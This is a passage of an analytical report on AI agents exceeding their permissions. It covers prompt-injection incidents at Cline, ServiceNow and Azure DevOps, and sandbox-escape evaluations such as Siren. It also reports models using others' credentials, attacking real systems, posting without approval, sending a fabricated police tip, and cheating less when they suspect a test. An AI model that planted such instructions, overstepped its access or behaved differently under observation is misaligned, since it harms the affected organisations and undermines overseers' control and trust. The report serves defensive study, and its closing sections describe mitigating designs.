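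The system, High Touch Support, could send someone a link for resetting an account's password. It failed to verify that the email address the person gave was the one registered for the account, so a stranger could receive the link, set a new password and take control. The strangers had no rights over the accounts and benefited from the recovery system's permissions.

According to This Week in Security, the hijackers could read direct messages, see contact details and dates of birth, and get into linked accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken several short account names with a resale value of more than $500,000.

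Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, lists 37 in that state. Meta's method makes the total closer to a maximum, although The Decoder treats it as a minimum. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users who had a password reset through the tool, did not use two-factor login, and had probably had a hacker in their account. Some of these may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The hijackers said their method failed against accounts with two-factor login, Krebs on Security reported, which is consistent with Meta leaving those accounts out.

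Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and made the affected users choose new passwords. The company denies that the AI was at fault. *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes a letter from Meta's lawyer Amber Hannah, who wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". If she is right, comparing the system with its specification would have exposed the fault, so it was an ordinary software error and not strictly a sanctioned route.

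Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes the system as a confused deputy. That description is correct because the bug removed the check on who was asking, and the system then used its permissions for anyone.

Impostors talk human support staff into handing over accounts too, according to Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security. That makes it doubtful as a general rule that a human support worker would have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email, as the article argues. The argument is more convincing at scale, because impostors would have had to fool human staff thousands of times, and somebody might have noticed a pattern. At Meta, the same sensitive operation ran for six weeks on accounts that had nothing in common.

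Stack Overflow proposes that the software use the login session to check that the person owns the account, as in Quarkslab's fix for the medical assistant. But people who need account recovery usually can't log in, so there may be no session. Comparing email addresses is enough if the user has forgotten their password but can still use the registered address. A user who has lost both needs another way to prove ownership, and the service has to decide, outside the model, what proof to accept.

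### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is a coding assistant whose source code is public on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming issues (problem reports and requests from users). The agent could run shell commands, and it read issues filed by anyone with a GitHub account. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

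The agent's permissions let it read the source code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. However, its job shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which used the contents of that storage without verifying them and held the publishing credentials. The agent's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, therefore went well beyond its permissions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the report on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version. The exposed token stayed valid, although the management page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens.

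On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline's developers replaced the release about eight hours later. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of computers may be smaller, since one person or automated build system can download a package several times.

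Cline rates the harm as low. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The grith.ai post stresses that OpenClaw has full system access and that nobody had agreed to install it. Cline's description of the outcome seems fair, but its safeguards did not limit the harm, since whoever held the token could have published something destructive and chose not to.

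The link between the agent and the stolen token is probable but not fully documented. In its post-mortem, Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but gives no record of the theft. Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies testing the attack on Cline's own repository and reports using a copy. If Cline's explanation is right, the attacker combined conventional hacking techniques with a sanctioned step, in which the agent ran commands it was allowed to run.

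Cline's fixes are mostly to the systems around the agent. It removed the sorting agent, and any similar automation in the future will have read-only access and no shell. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared storage. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a cryptographic record linking it to a specific version of the source code. When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works. Cline is also setting up a formal process with deadlines for answering reports like Khan's. Such a process might have prevented the incident even without the technical changes.

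### Advice from an agent inside Meta

In March 2026, an in-house agent at Meta caused a security incident by posting on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, a software engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had asked on the forum. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval.

Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. According to Futurism, engineers then had almost two hours of access to large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

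Meta also emphasised that the agent had made no technical changes itself, which is a reasonable objection to headlines about a rogue agent. The agent only posted advice, and access grew through the permissions of the employee who followed it. Meta's own engineers gained access to the data, but the agent did not. On a strict definition, the case isn't privilege escalation by an agent.

The case still belongs here because two people stood between the agent and the data, and the exposure happened anyway. The engineer never got to decide whether to post the answer. The second employee chose to act on it, apparently because they trusted it. An approval prompt before posting would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake. A second check of the change by someone responsible for the data would have worked regardless of where the advice came from.

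The details that would settle this, such as what the agent recommended and whether anyone reviewed the change, are not public. Meta doesn't seem to have announced a remedy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* describes the case as alleged and relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm what happened.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Its Now Assist agents have a feature called agent discovery, which lets them find other agents and pass work to them. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that a user with very few rights could exploit agent discovery.

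Costello tested ServiceNow's agents with a user who could create support tickets but not read other people's. The user put instructions in a ticket, and an administrator later asked an agent to process it. That agent could not carry out the instructions alone, so it recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into one the user could read. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in all of these tests.

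By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task. They stayed within those permissions, as the first half of the delegation rule requires, but violated the second half because sorting a ticket doesn't require reading an unrelated one or assigning roles.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The attack did depend on settings that customers control. A customer can put agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that a harmless agent can't recruit a powerful one, and can require a person to approve each use of a sensitive tool. But by default, agents that a customer publishes to the same channel join one team and become visible to one another, often without the customer realising it.

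The behaviour is intended, but that doesn't answer the criticism. A customer who never noticed the setting has not decided to let a ticket's author trigger an administrator's agents. Supervised tools would let the administrator decide, but the administrator would have to read the requests more carefully than most users of coding agents do.

In October 2025, Costello found a second problem that was partly a technical exploit. According to AppOmni, weak authentication let an outsider impersonate any ServiceNow user. Costello judged the risk from this flaw alone to be fairly small. It became severe because every customer who installed the agent software also received an example agent that could create records in any table. An outsider posing as an administrator could use this agent to create a new account with full administrative rights.

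ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the example agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that nobody had seen attackers exploit the flaw. Costello's demonstration of agent discovery had relied on the capabilities of an agent with the same name, so removing the example agent limited the damage from both problems, although ServiceNow had accepted only one of them as a flaw.

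### Microsoft's tool server and agent builder

Microsoft provides an official tool server that connects Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. An agent that uses this server has all the permissions of the developer running it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a demonstration by researchers in which these permissions gave someone access to a project that was closed to them.

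The attacker in the demonstration had access to only one project. They proposed a code change there whose description contained instructions invisible to human reviewers. When a developer with wider access asked an agent to review the change, the agent fetched confidential pages from another project and posted them where the attacker could read them. Azure DevOps allowed this because the developer had access to both projects.

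Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside content so that a model can more easily tell it from instructions. Microsoft applied it to the tools that returned wiki pages and build information, but not to the one that returned descriptions of code changes. The researchers note that closing this gap would make the attack harder but not impossible. A firmer limit would be to require separate approval for access to confidential pages from other projects, since an agent reviewing a change in one project rarely needs them.

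Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed the problem for follow-up. Underhill's account, dated 22 July 2026, gives no date for a fix and mentions no victims. The case closely resembles the first ServiceNow demonstration, in that someone with few rights wrote text that a colleague with more rights would later give to an agent. Microsoft handled its case as a security problem, whereas ServiceNow treated its case as a matter of configuration.

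Less is certain about a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The official record of CVE-2026-21520, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from 22 January. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reports that an outsider could view sensitive information without logging in, and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix and lists it as not exploited. A press article, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, credits Capsule Security with the discovery and dates the fix to 15 January.

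The article calls the flaw indirect prompt injection, which would make it similar to the other cases. But the official description is too general to show whose permissions the agent used or which check was missing, so the comparison below leaves out this case.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists each case under the channel where a missing check contributed most to expanding access. Several cases involved more than one channel. For instance, Cline's agent received instructions through an issue and ran them with a tool, which led to access to a credential belonging to a different job.

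| Case | Channel | Initiator | Permissions used | Missing check | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Tool | Outsiders | The recovery system's | Whether the email address belonged to the account | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over |
| Cline release | Tool | Outsider | The sorting agent's, then the release job's | Whether a stranger's text could lead to shell commands | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package |
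| Meta's internal incident | Approval | Agent, after an insider's request | Those of the employee who followed the advice | Approval of the post and verification of the advice | Data open to unauthorised staff for almost two hours |
| ServiceNow agent discovery | Delegation | Insider with few rights | The administrator's | Whether the recruited agent's actions served the task | None reported (demonstration) |
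| ServiceNow impersonation | Delegation, after an exploit | Outsider | The impersonated user's | Proof of identity, and a limit on the example agent | None reported (demonstration) |
| Azure DevOps tool server | Delegation | Insider with access to one project | The reviewing developer's | Whether the review required access to another project | None reported (demonstration) |

Outsiders started both of the incidents that harmed customers, but incidents started by outsiders are also more likely to become public. The Instagram hijackers advertised their method and defaced famous accounts. Meta then had to notify state authorities, so there is a fairly precise count of those affected. The altered version of Cline sat in a public registry where anyone could inspect it. The incident inside Meta, by contrast, became public because a journalist obtained internal documents.

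An agent that gives its own user too much access is much less likely to make the news, because no outsider is locked out of an account and the log shows an authorised employee doing something permitted. The billing role that Claude tried to assign at Anthropic is public only because Anthropic chose to mention it. The table therefore probably understates the share of cases that begin with an agent or an employee's ordinary request, though the reports don't show by how much.

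Commercial interest affects the demonstrations. On 19 November 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a product for detecting prompt injection in ServiceNow's agents, and its article on agent discovery promotes the same product. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni reported. But security firms have more reason to examine products with many corporate customers than agents that a company builds for itself, and more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones.

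Official vulnerability records are also selective. Microsoft assigns CVE numbers even to some cloud service flaws that it has already fixed and that require no action from customers. The security company ZeroPath complains that one such record, for Azure DevOps in May 2026, doesn't identify the affected component. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the record for ServiceNow's authentication flaw, appeared in January, more than ten weeks after the fix. Behaviour that a vendor calls intended may never get a record. A rising count of CVEs for agents could therefore reflect more attacks, more research or a change in disclosure policy.

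Tools account for two of the three real incidents but almost all of the people known to have been affected, because a single missing check exposed thousands of Instagram accounts. Calculating a rate from either count would require knowing how many agents were in use and how many requests they handled, as well as a way to find unreported cases.

As far as the published accounts show, no agent in the six cases sought access for its own purposes. This is weak evidence that such behaviour is rare. Even if 39% of all incidents involved it, a random sample of six would include no examples about one time in twenty. The six cases are also far from a random sample, because an outsider's planted instruction leaves text that investigators can find, while an agent's reasons are much harder to establish.

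## What models do when a permission stands in their way

Published incidents can't show how often agents seek extra access when nobody is attacking them. Developers can test this by giving a model a routine task, leaving something useful just beyond its limits and recording what it does. Anthropic published results from one such evaluation, Siren, on 24 November 2026.

### Siren's weakened sandboxes

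*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) introduced Siren, a test that puts a model in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service, would help the model finish its task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic built 26 of these sandboxes and combined them with different tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The instructions never tell the model that it may leave, though some mention a deadline or tell it to search thoroughly. A stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one, so a model that gets out can't affect real systems.

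Siren has three measures. A model reaches outside if it accesses, or tries to access, anything beyond the boundary. It uses outside material if it then works with what it found there. That use is misaligned if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. A model that opened a file outside the sandbox but did nothing with it would count only as reaching outside.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards in its released products. The four most recent, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. For each of these four, then, more than nine in ten instances of reaching outside did not lead to misuse. The rate of misaligned use was higher for two earlier versions of Mythos, Anthropic's line of most powerful models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Reaching outside matters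 even without misuse, because a confidential file loses some of its protection once a model reads it.

Faisal also cites a separate escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, which showed a similar pattern. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules to the models' instructions, including one to stop and report when the task required something they had not been given. This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, the rate for the four recent models fell to about 2% or less, so the smaller reductions must be for Mythos 5 or 5.1.

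The original wording also encouraged some of the crossings. Some scenarios gave the model wide powers over its machine, or asked it to search thoroughly and report where it had looked. Removing this text lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed it by at most six points. An instruction to search everywhere gives a model some reason to think that looking is part of the job, which may help explain why the recent models often looked but rarely misused anything.

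Another change gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Previously, a model that found an opening could either use it or give up on the task. The tool reduced the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When Anthropic combined the stated rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, no model reached outside in more than 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use disappeared in five of the six models and fell to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

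Siren tests whether a model will cross a limit when it can. It doesn't specifically test sanctioned routes, and a model that never leaves its sandbox could still use a permitted tool to assign an overly broad role, as Claude tried to do in the billing case. Anthropic also cautions that the rates come from tempting scenarios and don't measure risk in ordinary use. It adds that the extra instructions don't replace fixing a weak sandbox.

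### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misuse is less reassuring if the model recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Mythos 5.2's system card, the report on a model's behaviour and safety that Anthropic publishes with each release. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

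Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released as a version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating on a task rather than gaining access.

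A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its environment is fake. When Anthropic simulated hacking exercises for its September assessment, its newest models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had concluded the environment was fake. Siren's rates could therefore be too low or too high.

Awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement between models. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score in the audits, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside material more than seven times as often in Siren. The comparison is rough because the audits used different scenarios.

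### Searching for access, and using what turns up

Anthropic's system cards had already described models looking for access nobody had given them. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. A separate risk report on Opus 4.6, covered in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, describes the model sending emails without permission.

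Anthropic's September assessment reports how often models showed a related behaviour, trying to escape a sandbox to finish a task that was impossible inside it. The tasks came from ordinary software, data and operations work. The assessment also includes a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In that exercise, Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into somebody else's system or deceiving a person.

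| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. An automated auditor ran both tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than fixed scenarios would produce.

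The models rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in these tests, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking exercises and misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. Good behaviour in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in another, or about how models use sanctioned routes, which none of these tests covers.

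Transcripts from training and from the hacking incidents contain more specific examples of models using credentials they came across:

- In a simulated ticket purchase during training, Mythos 5 did not see a payment card assigned to it but had access to a colleague's. It noted that using the card without clear authorization might be financial misuse, then used it because this was a sandbox anyway.
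- An early version of Opus 4.6, which had reached a real organisation's machine during a hacking exercise, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access.
- Mythos 5 used credentials that a security company's scanner had leaked to open the company's live database.

In the two real incidents, the models were doing hacking exercises, where much of the work is finding and using passwords. The payment card case is better evidence of how models behave in everyday tasks, though the shop was simulated.

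Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The use of link shorteners is close to a sanctioned route, because the model combined a tool it had with a service that anyone may use. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world effects.

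None of this evidence shows how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, after the hacking incidents. Software selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them and found nothing as severe as the four known incidents. Severe cases of that kind therefore seem to be rare. But the search could have missed an agent that obtained too broad a role inside a company's own systems, because its transcript might not have shown signs of internet access.

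### Proposals and refusals

In July 2026, an agent tried to use someone else's approval procedure by proposing a malicious change to a public software project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge when its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

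Outsiders normally contribute to such a project by proposing changes. Anyone can propose one, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. An agent that persuades the maintainer gains influence over software that other people run, without breaking into the project. In this case the maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American, AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but called the episode its clearest example of an agent directing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour at a real person without specific instructions to do so.

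The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but that average means little because the models differed so much. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. The rate also doesn't apply to a released coding assistant, because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against misuse.

Models also respond differently to a refusal. In a limited set of experiments, Anthropic replayed its own incidents to see how models would react if auto mode blocked them. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information. An internal research model rarely continued after a block, but auto mode would have blocked only 7% of its actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise.

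### Did the models think it was a simulation?

When the models explained their actions, they said that nothing around them was real. Some evidence supports this explanation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in the simulated hacking exercise, it treated the whole environment as fake in its written reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors.

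The real incidents are harder to explain this way. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% of its evidence as real.

Stronger evidence that the target was real also did little to change Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic added this evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays. It abandoned its original route only after an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

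Two other models did not rely on the belief that their environment was simulated. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. The mistaken belief may have made overstepping easier for Mythos 5, but it can't be the general cause.

The stated belief can still mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it was given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but only about 1% when it had access to the model's reasoning.

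### Instructions that left the limit unstated

Unclear instructions have stronger experimental support. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four hacking incidents specified which systems the model could attack. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, researchers varied what the model saw and measured how often it interacted with the real company's site:

| What researchers added | Rate of interaction |
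|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behaviour depended far more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real. Siren's results with stated rules are consistent with this.

A list of prohibitions can also leave gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved killing through a police form that was open to anyone, so no access control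 blocked it. The police department's system marked the tip as spam.

The instructions are not solely to blame for the models' behavior, since a reasonable person would know not to invent evidence about a killing. Opus 4.7 initially claimed authorization in 75% of answers, but when researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always acknowledged that it did not. The question came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, even though the model could work out the answer.

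Instructions also become less effective as a task goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Siren's rules might therefore work less well in sessions lasting many hours than its overall results suggest.

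Sometimes the problem was that the model had no proper way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a real organisation's system. Siren's reporting tool offers a less drastic way out, which may be why it helped.

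### What training rewarded

Instructions affect when a model oversteps, but models given the same instructions still differ widely. Anthropic suspects the main reason is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in its tasks. A model that has repeatedly earned rewards by getting around obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

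Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward-hack, then ran it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models did. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't establish that accidental reward hacking caused the real incidents.

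Anthropic found flawed tasks in Mythos 5's training. Some had no available solution, and the model responded by guessing passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords or bypassing logins. But it justified reckless or dishonest acts as harmless simulation in only about 0.025% of training episodes, and this became less common as training went on. Milder forms of self-serving reasoning did not increase. Anthropic therefore found no single root cause.

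Anthropic also found that models can be trained to show restraint. Some training tasks put a legitimate obstacle in the model's way and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and one without, then released the one without because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, training from a midway point with a wider set of these tasks reduced the average severity of biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out. It thinks that training on boundaries may also explain why newer models did better in Siren, but hasn't established this.

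The released version of Mythos 5 also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary questions to the user, which may have made it less likely to ask whether it could use something. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of this penalty separately.

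## System designs that keep permissions from growing

Engineers need limits that hold even when a model tries to cross them, or when a user or approver makes a mistake. Anthropic recommends building these limits into the agent's environment before steering the model, because training and automated review affect what an agent tends to do but not what it can do.

### Keeping keys and settings out of the agent's reach

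An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox, whether the leak would have been caused by a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. The ability to turn off the sandbox should be protected the same way, and Anthropic's products have handled it in two ways.

In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. This allows exceptions for commands that the sandbox would block, but a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can also lead the process to run a command without the sandbox. Anthropic recorded 84% fewer permission prompts after introducing the sandbox, because the agent can work inside it mostly without asking for approval.

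In the first version of Cowork, users could not exempt a command from the sandbox. The whole agent, including its harness, ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. In the terms of the 1976 safety question, Anthropic had left out the command that could add this right. Users could still widen the agent's access by sharing another folder or connecting an outside service.

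Under this design, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start, because the agent that might have helped diagnose the problem was inside it. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts which files and networks that code can reach.

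Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and broke when the machine's software changed. Some also needed programs on the user's own computer. This second change probably matters more for permissions, because the virtual machine's limits no longer apply to the servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

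Developers can now build a similar arrangement for other agents. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) presents three prototypes in which an agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs outside a sandbox but executes every command inside it. The prototypes can also let code use a credential without seeing it. In Deno's hosted sandbox, Willison explains, the code holds a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key in requests to an approved service. Hostile code therefore can't steal the key, but it can still do anything the key permits at that service.

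Permission settings need protection from outsiders as well as from the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's settings could take effect without the user's consent. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read project settings only after the user answers.

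In the February 2026 exercise, Claude Code completed a deceived employee's harmful request in 24 of 25 tries, which shows why some limits must hold even against the user's own requests. Defences in the model check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had submitted the request. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Limits on network destinations and readable files would have stopped the request regardless of who made it. All 25 tries used one request, so the rate is weak evidence about other requests, but the case for these limits doesn't depend on the rate.

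Such limits also block users who have a good reason to cross them. If users can lift the limits themselves, someone deceiving them only has to persuade them to do that too. Companies can avoid this by having an administrator set the limits. For example, Anthropic lets business customers restrict which folders Cowork users may share.

### Tracking what influenced an action

Fixed boundaries apply equally to every request, whether it came from the user or a stranger's email, but in other designs the limits depend on the request's origin. One of these, SEAgent (Ji et al., January 2026), uses mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules override the choices of individual users and programs.

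Ji and colleagues first give each tool five labels. These record what the tool acts on (local data, an outside service or the physical world); whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its results are trusted or "unfiltered"; and whether those results contain personal data. Agents and databases get similar trust labels, and databases also get a privacy label. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them.

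While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its policies, starting with the most specific. It follows the first policy that matches, and either allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If none matches, it allows the call.

One of the policies reads, in simplified form:

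deny *A* → … → *B* if *A* is an unfiltered agent and *B* is a tool of more than low sensitivity.

Ji and colleagues test SEAgent on a smart home. A user has installed a web-browsing agent from an unverified source, and that agent sends hidden instructions to a second agent that controls the front door. The lock agent has permission to open the door, so a check on its permissions alone would let the call through. SEAgent finds a path from the unfiltered browsing agent to a highly sensitive tool, blocks the call and warns the user. This addresses the confused deputy problem because the decision depends on what influenced the lock agent as well as on what that agent is permitted to do.

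The table compares SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own isolated compartment and model under a central planner.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% at the planner, 3–6% in a compartment | 0% |
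| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63% | 37% | 68% |

In the database attacks, SEAgent's policies took effect about as often as the attacks had succeeded without protection. The model was evidently still following the planted text, and the policies blocked the resulting actions. The checks took a few thousandths of a second.

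SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, an agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also leave a real risk unchecked.

The policies may not suit an agent whose job is to act on outside documents, even though they raised few false alarms on these tasks. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness and resistance to attacks on different benchmarks. Another of their policies blocks sensitive changes that follow from unfiltered external content. If an operator gave an inbox that label, SEAgent would block payment of genuine invoices as well as forged ones. The evidence on cooperating agents is also limited. The smart-lock test is a single case, and Ji and colleagues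 switched the policies off in their larger multi-agent benchmark, so it measures only overhead and task success.

Tracking is harder when the agent remembers earlier requests. If the graph persisted, one web search would make everything the agent did afterwards suspect. If SEAgent cleared the graph but kept the agent's context, an instruction planted during one request could take effect during the next, with no record of its origin. SEAgent therefore clears both after each request, then restores the earlier entries that seem relevant, along with their recorded origins. With this memory switched on, the share of correct calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. On two-tool tasks, the share fell from 74% to 50%.

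Two design choices make SEAgent less mandatory than its name suggests. It allows anything that no policy forbids, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything its policy doesn't list. When SEAgent prompts the user, it also offers the option "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rules. This exception is a standing approval, but a much narrower one than permission to run any Python program.

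Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them. Anthropic's account of the billing role mentions no outside source. If there was none, none of SEAgent's test policies would have matched, and the default would have let the agent grant itself the administrator role.

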